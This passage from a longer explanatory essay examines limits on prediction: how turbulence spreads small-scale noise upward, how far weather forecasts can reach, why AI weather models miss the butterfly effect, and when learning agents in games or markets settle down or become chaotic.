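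Later studies found the same upward spread in other models. Ortiz and colleagues used a model closer to a real fluid. It kept the form of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, but allowed only wavenumbers spaced by a constant factor. The randomness persisted whether the flow started rough or started smooth and later became rough.

Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026), in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, ran a shell model 1,024 times from each of 256 starting states. Noise reached the largest eddies within one turnover time, and a single microscopic disturbance at the start had the same effect as continuous noise. They then replaced the smallest eddies with a neural network that estimated their effects. When the network contained no randomness, disturbances to the starting state spread much too slowly. A simulation that leaves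 out small, fast processes can therefore make a system look more predictable than it is, even if it gets the averages right.

### Objections from viscosity, the atmosphere and mathematics

The sum above has infinitely many terms, but a real fluid has a smallest eddy. Below a certain size, viscosity smooths the flow, and errors grow as in ordinary chaos. In principle, a forecaster with exact equations and no noise could therefore forecast as far ahead as they liked by making the initial error small enough.

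Valadão and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy needed to extend the forecast. With the Reynolds number that Bandak and colleagues used, forecasting one extra turnover time of the largest eddies would require an initial error of around 10^(−6,560) of the wind speed. Thermal noise disturbs the air by far more than that, so the forecaster could never use such accuracy. If viscosity were the only effect, the forecaster could keep extending the forecast by making the initial error much smaller each time, but thermal noise makes the limit intrinsic. A forecaster who tried to remove the noise by tracking every molecule would face the pinball problem again, with far more balls.

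Viscosity also weakens the popular idea that a butterfly's wingbeat can change the weather. When Valadão and colleagues added a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies to a shell model, viscosity shrank it by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow. In real air, such a disturbance could fade until it was indistinguishable from thermal noise.

Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues raise a different objection in papers cited by *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They argue that Lorenz's 1969 model is unfit for estimating the atmosphere's limit. One reason for caution is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow and a statistical shortcut for the interactions between eddies. Two-dimensional turbulence typically has the steep spectrum for which the sum has no limit. Any limit in days estimated from this model is therefore doubtful, and estimates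 for real weather need better models and measurements. The objection affects the case for the general mechanism less, because neither the sum nor the shell models depend on Lorenz's equations.

The largest gap is mathematical. Bandak and colleagues present their result as a conjecture for real fluids, and Ortiz and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had tested it on the full three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, even in simulation. Spontaneous stochasticity requires a rough flow, which was part of the difficulty. Bandak and colleagues started their runs from rough states because a smooth flow would first have to become rough by itself. At the time, nobody had proved that smooth flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

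OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, dated 8 September, that a fluid which starts at rest and experiences only a smooth force can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that a version of it passed the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's agents also proved that a frictionless fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), a paper from November, constructs smooth starting flows that develop singularities in a periodic box.

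These proofs show that a flow that starts smooth can stop being smooth, even with viscosity. But they concern specially constructed flows and don't establish that what follows a breakdown is random with definite probabilities. Mailybaev and Moriconi describe spontaneous stochasticity in the full equations as "a research program rather than a settled statement". *Wave collapse proliferation as a mechanism for anomalous dissipation and spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) mentions only one rigorous proof of it for an equation that describes a whole field, and that equation models a substance carried by a flow.

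Laboratory evidence is also indirect. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) says that experiments support the theory of how particles separate in turbulence, but that nobody has yet observed spontaneous stochasticity itself in a laboratory flow. The case for a strict limit in real fluids is therefore strong but incomplete.

### What a system needs for a strict limit

Chaos alone doesn't produce this kind of limit. The system also needs a particular structure:

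- It has many levels, and the lower levels act so much faster than the higher ones that the total time for an error to climb stays finite, however many levels there are.
- Small differences grow at each level and then disturb the level above.
- Some disturbance that nobody can remove enters near the bottom, and it is not so weak that ordinary chaos takes a long time to amplify it.

The total time can grow without limit even if each level is faster than the one above. Suppose the times for successive steps were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum would eventually pass any number, but it would reach only about 14.4 after a million levels, so a forecaster might mistake it for a fixed limit. In the k^(−5/3) case, the times shrink by the same factor at every step, which keeps the sum finite.

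Errors can also climb from small scales to large ones in systems other than fluids. Tuteri and Freitas (2026), in *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, simulated a chain of pendulums in which each rod was half as long and each weight half as heavy as the one before. Thermal noise spread from the smallest pendulums to the largest within a fraction of the largest one's period. Each weight's motion affected the whole chain, so errors can climb even when levels interact with more than their immediate neighbours.

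Whether there is a strict limit depends on the number of levels, however. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* analyses a toy atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with only two levels, one slow and one fast. The fast variables make very small errors grow quickly. Once the error exceeds the typical size of the fast variables, it grows at the slower rate of the large-scale motion, and the fast variables hardly affect the rest of the forecast. Fast processes beneath slow ones, which a market of AI agents may well have, are therefore not enough to create a strict limit.

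## How close is weather forecasting to its limit?

The usual estimate of the limit of atmospheric predictability is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit Lorenz with it. The report found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

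A five-day doubling time doesn't by itself limit how far ahead forecasts can reach. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days, so the horizon formula for ordinary chaos gives a two-week horizon when the initial error is about a seventh of the tolerance. Each halving of the initial error would add five days. The extrapolation therefore described a practical limit, although meteorologists came to treat it as an intrinsic one. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, predictability in the Northern Hemisphere lasted 19 to 29 days in the report's own simulations, depending on the kind of error that Charney's group introduced.

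### Estimates from twin experiments

Most later estimates come from twin experiments, in which two runs of a weather model start almost identically, like the two copies of the simulated market. The estimated limit is the time the runs take to differ as much as the weather on two random days of the same season. Researchers compare the runs only with each other, not with real weather, so the model counts as perfect and the only error is the small initial difference.

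In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (2018), Judt used a global model with a 4-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate most thunderstorms directly. His twin runs started out identical except for random temperature differences of about a hundredth of a degree. For two days the difference between the runs grew mainly through thunderstorms and other small-scale weather. From then until about day 13, it grew along with the large highs and lows of the mid-latitudes. Judt put the average limit for the whole globe at two to three weeks. According to Vonich and Hakim, his experiments and similar ones by Tobias Selz give a limit of 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

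The two phases correspond to a change in the slope of the atmosphere's energy spectrum, from roughly k^(−3) for features wider than about 400 kilometres to roughly k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. Only the k^(−5/3) slope gives a strict limit by itself. But going from a weather system 5,000 kilometres across to one of 400 kilometres takes fewer than four halvings in size, so the k^(−3) range adds only a few turnover times and the total time stays finite. This argument is rough because, as Judt points out, the theory strictly applies only to idealised turbulence.

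Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, asked how much forecasters could gain from better measurements of the atmosphere's starting state. They ran the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' 9-kilometre model ten times from each of six dates, three in winter and three in summer. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in them in one set of runs, and by a tenth of that in the other. The tenfold improvement extended useful forecasts of mid-latitude weather by up to five days, from about 10 days to about 15. It extended forecasts of small-scale events such as thunderstorms much less.

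One of their cases illustrates the loss of predictability. In early January 2016, a cold surge hit northern Europe, while temperatures over most of the United States were near normal. The model's forecast from 15 days earlier missed the surge. A second run, started from almost the same state, predicted slightly warmer weather than usual in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States.

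A single tenfold improvement can't show whether the gains ever stop, so *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) varied the initial error in ten steps, from its present size down to a thousandth of it. In ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, each reduction by a given factor at first extended the forecast horizon by the same amount of time, as in ordinary chaos. Once the error had fallen to about a tenth of its present size, the gains began to shrink, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. This is shorter than Judt's figure partly because Selz and Craig used an earlier cutoff, the point at which the spread in the winds reached a quarter of its maximum. ICON's grid was also coarser here, at 20 kilometres or more, because a finer one would have needed too much computing for such long runs.

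If ICON's results are right, today's forecasters still face a practical limit, and the intrinsic limit would begin to dominate once the starting data improved roughly tenfold.

Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a much higher estimate by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth, whose method ignores how errors grow. They start from the random quantum properties of sunlight. As the atmosphere absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, energy carrying unknown noise replaces the energy that carried information about the starting state. They calculate that this takes 129 days, give or take 7, and conclude that no forecast could reach further. Even if they are right, the atmosphere's real limit may be far lower, because chaos can ruin a forecast long before the energy is replaced, as it does in pinball.

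### How far forecasts reach in 2026

The standard test of a forecast uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up. A map of this height shows the large weather systems. Forecasters correlate the predicted departures from the seasonal normal with the observed ones, and usually call a forecast useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. By this test, the best single forecasts were useful about 10 days ahead in 2019, up from 7 days thirty years earlier, according to Zhang and colleagues.

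More recent sources put the reach of forecasts at around two weeks. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) says the medium range ends there, and that AI models now rival physics-based ones within it. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) says AI models excel up to 15 days. Beucler and colleagues add that AI models have begun to match physics-based models about a month ahead, but on scores for probabilities, which don't require knowing the weather on a given day. NSF NCAR's *Chasing subseasonal forecasts with AI* says reliable forecasts for two weeks to two months ahead are still largely out of reach.

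All these figures are for large-scale weather. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, stresses that each quantity has its own horizon, and some are very short. An ensemble forecast consists of many runs from slightly different starting states. Forecasters read the runs as a range of probabilities, and averaging them improves the forecast by cancelling some of the random errors in the single runs.

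| Quantity | Approximate horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall from storms and storm systems | 1–2 days | Kieu |
| Strength of a tropical cyclone after its peak | 1–3 days | Kieu |
| Large-scale weather, single forecast | 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Large-scale weather, ensemble forecast | up to 23 days | Vonich and Hakim |

A cyclone's path is easier to forecast than its strength. Zhang and colleagues report that five-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts did in 1990.

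Single forecasts of large-scale weather are thus within about a week of most estimates of the limit. The remaining gap is mainly due to ignorance. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explains that errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters by comparison.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and can extend its forecast for weeks by using each prediction as the next starting point. GraphCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the experiment used data from 2020.

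The researchers began each case with an ordinary forecast and compared it with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would alter the total error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, ran the forecast again and repeated this many times. They first fitted only two days of weather, then lengthened the period in three-day steps.

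They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and fitted each starting state to the following 14 days. The average error at ten days, measured as a weighted mean of squared errors, fell by 86 per cent. The smallest reduction was 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they also used more precise arithmetic and fitted each starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height were measurably better than the ordinary ones for 33 days, and stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

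Vonich and Hakim describe this as an existence proof that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states. They argue that no such states should exist if the prevailing view is right. Their changes to the starting states were about as large as typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so they might correct real mistakes. On average, the changes strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

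But nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding each starting state required data on the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way of finding the right starting state in real time. The corrections also don't transfer well between cases. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. The corrections to temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two, so recent corrections are little help with a new forecast.

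Hindsight also weakens the result as evidence about the intrinsic limit. Suppose that thunderstorms do make the large-scale weather unpredictable after two weeks. Someone who knows what the weather did can still search for a starting state from which GraphCast produces something similar. The search could succeed because small changes at the start of a chaotic model have large effects later, and it can adjust 10.8 million numbers. Finding such a state would not show that anyone could have predicted the weather in advance.

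The forecasts fitted to 14 days kept some of their advantage until about day 30. A simple explanation is that a run still close to the real weather on day 14 resembles a new forecast started around then, which should be of some use for another week or two. The later days may therefore not be a fairer test, even though the search had not used them.

Vonich and Hakim give three reasons to doubt that they merely fitted the outcome. The starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so it can't simply store that weather. Ten times as many rounds of adjustment did not appreciably improve the result. Twelve cases based on a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar results.

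They also tried the adjusted starting states in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had mainly corrected mistakes about the atmosphere, they should have helped both models about equally. But Pangu-Weather's average reduction in error peaked at 21 per cent on day 4, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The comparison is slightly unfair because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the adjusted information, but much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from starting states that compensated for its own faults.

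A follow-up from November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, makes this more likely. Vonich and Hakim kept the starting states fixed and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. A correction described by about 90,000 numbers, in a model with 36.7 million parameters, cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. At least in this kind of search, either a wrong starting state or a wrong model can therefore explain the same forecast error.

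They then adjusted both together, but kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Over ten days, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error in the 500-hectopascal height by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without this condition. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The part of the correction that helps both models is therefore worth pursuing, but it is far smaller than the original result suggested. Vonich and Hakim had read the 30-day forecasts as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit, but they now say that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about that reading.

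This challenge does not overturn the two-week limit, but the limit's history is a reason to be cautious about any announced limit. The original figure depended on the size of the initial error, and later figures depend on models of the atmosphere, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Part of the limit now considered intrinsic may turn out to be practical. A useful test would be to put the adjusted starting states into a physics-based model that simulates thunderstorms. If its forecasts also stayed close to the real weather for a month, it would be much harder to attribute GraphCast's result to peculiarities of that model.

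### AI models without a butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested how tiny differences in starting conditions grow in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. They expected the very fast initial growth that sets the limit in physics-based models, but didn't find it.

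Their 2026 study extended the test to six AI models with very different designs. They started five runs of each model from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this pattern.

In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's large model Aurora, small differences grew at the same slow rate whatever their size, as in ordinary chaos, so the forecast horizon kept lengthening as the initial differences shrank. GraphCast showed a limit of 15 to 17 days, but this came from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which acted as extra disturbances. They were spread evenly over the globe rather than concentrated where it was raining. Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, showed fast early growth of differences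 on graphics processors, which use less precise arithmetic, but not when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce ensembles by adding their own randomness. In all four, differences between runs spread to larger scales over five days, as they should. But the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small differences poorly. The evidence for this second finding is limited, because all the runs began on one date in June 2021, and in three of the models the smallest differences were already near their maximum at the start, so they had little room to grow. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with much smaller differences, and these failed to grow as expected.

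Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are the more reliable guide to the limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly, and that the AI models are right to leave out the rapid growth of those errors. Good forecast scores can't settle which kind of model to trust. Errors as large as today's grow at similar rates in both kinds, so ordinary forecasts hardly test what would happen to tiny ones.

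### Better forecasts from coarser data

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of AI forecasts to coarse-graining, which means describing a system only by its large or slow features. ERA5 leaves out individual thunderstorms, and many AI models learn from snapshots taken 6 or 24 hours apart.

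They tested this on a version of Lorenz's two-level toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Some neural networks learned from the complete data, at every time step of the simulation. Others learned only from the slow variables, at intervals up to ten times as long. In the networks trained on the complete data, small differences grew rapidly, much as in the true system, and the forecasts of the slow variables were bad. In those trained on the coarsest data, errors in the slow variables grew about an eighth as fast, and the forecasts were about seven times as accurate.

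A network can forecast better when it is trained without the fast variables. These variables do influence the slow ones, but a network can learn their average influence without tracking each of them. A network that does track them gets some of them slightly wrong, and those errors grow quickly and spread to the slow variables. Leaving out the fast variables loses some information but also removes the fastest route by which errors spread.

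The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one repeatedly to make longer forecasts. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days, but those from the 1-hour network did so for only 2.0 days. Tiny differences also grew faster as the steps became shorter, approaching the rate in ICON.

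Part of this drop may occur because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast and can add an error each time. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the shorter steps only for filling in the hours between longer ones. Kieu likewise found that a simple AI model gave better forecasts with a single jump to the target date than with many small steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call the fast growth in the 1-hour network a real butterfly effect, since it doesn't reliably start where it rains and it produces too much small-scale variation. The toy atmosphere is better evidence. Networks that learned only its slow variables still lacked the butterfly effect even with the shortest step, so many small steps are not enough to create it.

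The toy atmosphere also helps narrow down the cause. Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but they emphasise that reconstructions such as ERA5 contain errors far larger than the tiny differences in their tests, so a network can't learn how such differences grow from that data. The toy data contained no such errors, and the butterfly effect still disappeared when Hassanzadeh and colleagues left out the fast variables. Coarse-graining is therefore enough to remove the effect, though errors in the data may contribute to its absence in real weather models.

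Another result supports the same conclusion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on ERA5 to work out yesterday's weather from today's. Its results were useful for 6.5 days into the past, while a matching network that ran forwards was useful for 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards like this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forwards, so those differences grow rapidly in a backward calculation. The network could run backwards only because it had learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

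That smoothness is mostly an advantage in forecasting next week's weather, although AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes. But it is a serious fault when a model is used to estimate how far ahead weather is predictable at all. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather implies that weather is predictable indefinitely, while ICON implies a limit of under two weeks. A model's forecasting record is therefore poor evidence that it has the right intrinsic limit.

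The analyst at the furniture company could make this mistake if she builds her simulated market from daily average prices. The simulation would leave out the rapid exchanges between agents within a day, and small differences might grow fastest in those exchanges in the real market. It may still forecast next month's average price of cardboard quite well. When she compares slightly altered copies of the simulation, its forecast horizon may keep growing as she makes the alterations smaller, and she might conclude that better data could extend her forecasts without limit.

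## Do agents that adapt to each other settle down?

How agents in a market react to each other largely determines whether small differences grow. If the agents eventually stop adjusting, most small differences fade and the market is easy to forecast, but if they never stop, the market may be chaotic.

Mathematicians study this question with games. A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A learning rule determines how a player's strategy changes from round to round, usually by making moves that have brought high payoffs more frequent. Some learning rules never lead players to an equilibrium, although economists often assume that players end up at one.

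### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other repeatedly. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each move at random a third of the time. In the model, each player uses move i with a frequency xᵢ, which changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − player's average payoff).

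This rule can keep both players changing their strategies. If Alice plays a lot of rock, Bob shifts towards paper. Alice then shifts towards scissors, and Bob towards rock. When a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the frequencies of their moves rise and fall forever in a regular pattern.

Sato and colleagues then made ties favour one player, and some starting points led to chaos. In one series of runs, a tie gave one player half a point and took half a point from the other. The first player began with 50 per cent rock, a little paper and the rest scissors. When paper started at 4 per cent, the Lyapunov exponent was clearly positive, so play was chaotic, but at 5 per cent it was practically zero and play was regular. Chaotic and regular starting points are so finely mixed that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary one is. Even so, each player's average payoff equals the equilibrium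 payoff.

Sato and colleagues also suggest why better learners might not make the game more predictable. If Bob's behaviour follows a regular pattern, Alice can extrapolate it and win more often, so patterns should not last between players who are good at spotting them. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic. This is plausible for rivals, but agents with a common interest, such as a buyer and a supplier coordinating deliveries, gain by being predictable to each other.

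Adding a third player can produce chaos even if the payoffs stay the same. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) shows that ordinary rock-paper-scissors becomes chaotic when each of three players plays the other two.

### Games with many moves and many players

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random. Each player had 50 moves, and the payoffs stayed fixed once drawn. The players gave every move a score and updated it each round:

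new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff the move would have earned this round.

The players then chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly they favour moves with high scores. The number α sets how fast they forget. If α is 0.01, an experience loses half its weight in about 69 rounds.

The outcome depended mainly on the length of the players' memory and on how their payoffs were related. The table combines these results with those from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018). "Short" and "long" memory are relative to β, because the outcome depends on the ratio α/β.

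| Players' payoffs | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One stable outcome | Mostly chaos |
| Unrelated | One stable outcome | Cycles or chaos |
| Aligned | One stable outcome | One of several stable outcomes |

One exception is a two-player game in which each player's gain is exactly the other's loss, where learning settles if the players forget at all. The outcome in the bottom right entry can also be hard to forecast, because the starting point determines which stable outcome the players reach, much as the first downloads helped determine which songs became hits in the song experiment.

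Some of the chaos had so many dimensions, or independent directions of movement, that it looked like noise. A move could remain extremely improbable for a long time, with a probability as low as 10^(−72), and then suddenly become a favourite. Galla and Farmer point out that an observer can learn to predict a cycle or simple chaos from past data by looking for earlier moments that resemble the present one. In chaos with many dimensions, close resemblances are so rare that no realistic amount of data would be enough. They conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past play.

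Sanders and colleagues extended the analysis to more players. They calculated that when payoffs are unrelated, learning settles on a single outcome only if

α/β > √(e × (p − 1)),

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.72 and β is rescaled to allow for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 11.5 for fifty, so fifty players have to forget seven times as fast, relative to β, as two. As p grows, the range of settings with reliably stable learning shrinks towards nothing. When payoffs are opposed, the unstable remainder is mostly chaotic.

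The formula assumes games with infinitely many moves. Simulations could check it only for small games, because ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion random payoffs. For this comparison, Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four moves each, and the formula matched those simulations less closely than it did for two players with 50 moves. They also counted a run as chaotic if it had not settled or repeated itself after 500,000 steps, although some runs look chaotic for a very long time before they settle.

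### Two roads to work

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simpler example of how stable learning breaks down, in which travellers choose between two routes every day. Suppose the journey time in minutes is 0.3 times the number of travellers on a wide road, and 0.7 times the number on a narrow one. With 100 travellers, the equilibrium has 70 on the wide road and 30 on the narrow one, and everyone's journey takes 21 minutes. This split also minimises total travel time.

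The travellers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method in machine learning. Each road has a weight, and travellers choose a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each day, they multiply a road's weight by 0.9512 for every minute the journey took, so slow roads lose weight faster. The model treats traffic as a continuous stream, so the share of travellers on a road equals the probability of choosing it.

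Suppose that 50 travellers take each road on the first day:

- The wide road takes 15 minutes, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9512^15, or about 0.236.
- The narrow road takes 35 minutes, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9512^35, or about 0.087.
- The wide road's share on the second day is 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.087), or about 73 per cent.

That is slightly too many. On the third day the share is within 0.1 percentage points of 70 per cent, and it stays there.

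With 200 travellers on the same roads, every journey takes twice as long, so travellers following the same rule react much more strongly. On the second day, 88 per cent take the wide road. This congests it badly, so only 55 per cent take it on the third day, and the traffic never settles. The table shows what happens as the number of travellers grows, always starting from an even split.

| Travellers | Share on the wide road | Average travel time above the minimum |
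|---|---|---|
| 100 | settles at 70% | 0% |
| 200 | alternates between about 57% and 83% | 8% |
| 300 | varies irregularly between about 30% and 99% | about 30% |
| 400 | repeats 97%, 13%, 100% | 78% |

With 300 travellers, the shares taking the wide road on the first seven days are 50, 95, 31, 99, 65, 80 and 48 per cent. If 151 travellers take it on the first day instead of 150, the daily shares in the two cases stay within about two percentage points of each other for a week. On day 17, the share is 30 per cent in one case and 62 per cent in the other.

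Chotibut and colleagues proved that the equilibrium becomes unstable when

N × ln(1/(1 − ε)) > 2 / (b × (1 − b)),

where N is the number of travellers, b is the wide road's equilibrium share and ε is the learning rate, the fraction of its weight that a road loses per minute. In the example, ε is 0.0488 and b is 0.7, so the limit is about 190 travellers. For small values of ε, halving the learning rate roughly doubles this number. But however small the rate is, enough travellers will exceed the limit if it stays fixed. The cause is congestion rather than the number of travellers as such. If the roads were widened in step with the traffic, so that journey times stayed the same, adding travellers would change nothing.

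If the two roads are equally good, heavy traffic produces only a two-day alternation. Nearly everyone can end up on one road one day and the other road the next, which almost doubles the average travel time but is easy to predict. If the roads differ, enough traffic always produces Li–Yorke chaos, which means there is an infinite set of starting points such that the traffic patterns from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and moving apart again. Other starting points may still lead to regular behaviour. The case with 400 travellers meets the definition, because a three-day cycle is enough to prove this kind of chaos, yet its traffic follows a predictable cycle.

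The average share on the wide road approaches 70 per cent in all four cases. An analyst can therefore use the equilibrium to predict the long-run average share, but she would underestimate travel times if she used it to predict those too.

### Can cleverer learning restore stability?

Letting travellers adjust their learning rate does not always prevent chaos. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2023) studies travellers who take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better on average and larger steps when the two have been about equal. It proves that Li–Yorke chaos still occurs if the roads differ and the learning rate never falls below a sufficiently high minimum. Even when daily traffic is chaotic, the roads become equally good on average over time, so the learning rate approaches a fixed value and the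 travellers end up following almost the original rule.

As with 400 travellers, the proof doesn't show that a typical course is chaotic. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues stress that the chaotic set may attract no other courses and that a regular cycle can exist beside it. But in one of their examples, the adaptive rule led to chaos from the same starting point that gave a regular cycle under the fixed rule.

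Mixing different kinds of learner doesn't guarantee stability either. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models travellers with different learning rates and initial preferences. The traffic still became chaotic when the two options differed and the travellers learned fast enough. The average share across the population approached its equilibrium value, but a single traveller's average behaviour might not.

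Bielawski and colleagues explain that agents in games of this kind reach equilibrium if their learning rates shrink towards zero. But the agents can first behave chaotically for a very long time, and the chaos may never end if the number of travellers keeps growing. An agent that has almost stopped learning would also be slow to adjust when a road closes.

### When learning provably stays regular

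The strongest results on the other side depend on who affects whom. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied players who interact only with their neighbours in a network. The players use Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running score for each action. It also has an exploration rate, which sets how often a player tries actions with lower scores. Learning is certain to settle if every player's exploration rate exceeds

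(number of neighbours) × (the most that one neighbour's switch can change the player's payoff).

This condition depends on how many neighbours each player has, not on the total number of players. In a ring of 1,000 players, each has two neighbours, so the exploration rate only has to exceed twice the largest effect of one neighbour. If all 1,000 interact with each other, it has to exceed 999 times that effect. Players who explore that much choose almost at random, and the outcome they settle on may be far from a Nash equilibrium. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also settle at lower exploration rates.

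Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, ruled out chaos for a large family of continuous learning rules when each player has only two options and at most one other player affects each player's payoff. Behaviour then either settles or follows a regular loop. The result holds for any number of players and doesn't otherwise restrict the payoffs. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, meets these conditions, and *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* shows that its players' behaviour follows closed loops. The conditions can't be relaxed much, because adding just a third option, as in rock-paper-scissors, allows chaos.

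Mistakes in learning can also help agents settle down. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) adds errors to several learning rules. In some cases the errors suppressed chaos and led the players to an equilibrium, but in others the dynamics remained chaotic.

A simple supply chain, in which each firm reacts mainly to the one before it, may come close to these stable cases. The furniture maker's market probably doesn't, because the firm's fifty agents and their rivals buy from the same suppliers, so each purchase affects the prices all the others face.

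### How far do these models apply to AI agents?

Real markets may not behave like typical random games, because their payoffs have structure. In the cardboard market, for example, every buyer wants low prices and every order affects capacity. The results on networks show that such structure can matter more than the number of players. Galla and Farmer argue that a game's memory and payoff settings indicate how learning will behave, because any particular game is a possible draw from their random collection, though it may not be a typical one. The finding that chaos becomes normal in large games is therefore a reason to check a market for instability, but it doesn't show how many markets are unstable.

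The learning rules are also simplifications. They describe people fairly well in simple games, and *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles among people playing in a laboratory. But *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) acknowledges that real players would probably change how they learn during a game.

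Agents built on language models fit these rules even less well, because their parameters usually stay fixed while they work. A purchasing agent's behaviour changes mainly when it adds to its notes on past orders, its owner rewrites its instructions, or the developer releases a new model. These changes can be large and sudden. An agent that reads in its notes that supplier B was cheapest yesterday may move all its orders there at once, as a learner with a very high learning rate would. A new model can change every agent that uses it on the same day, and none of the theorems covers such a sudden change.

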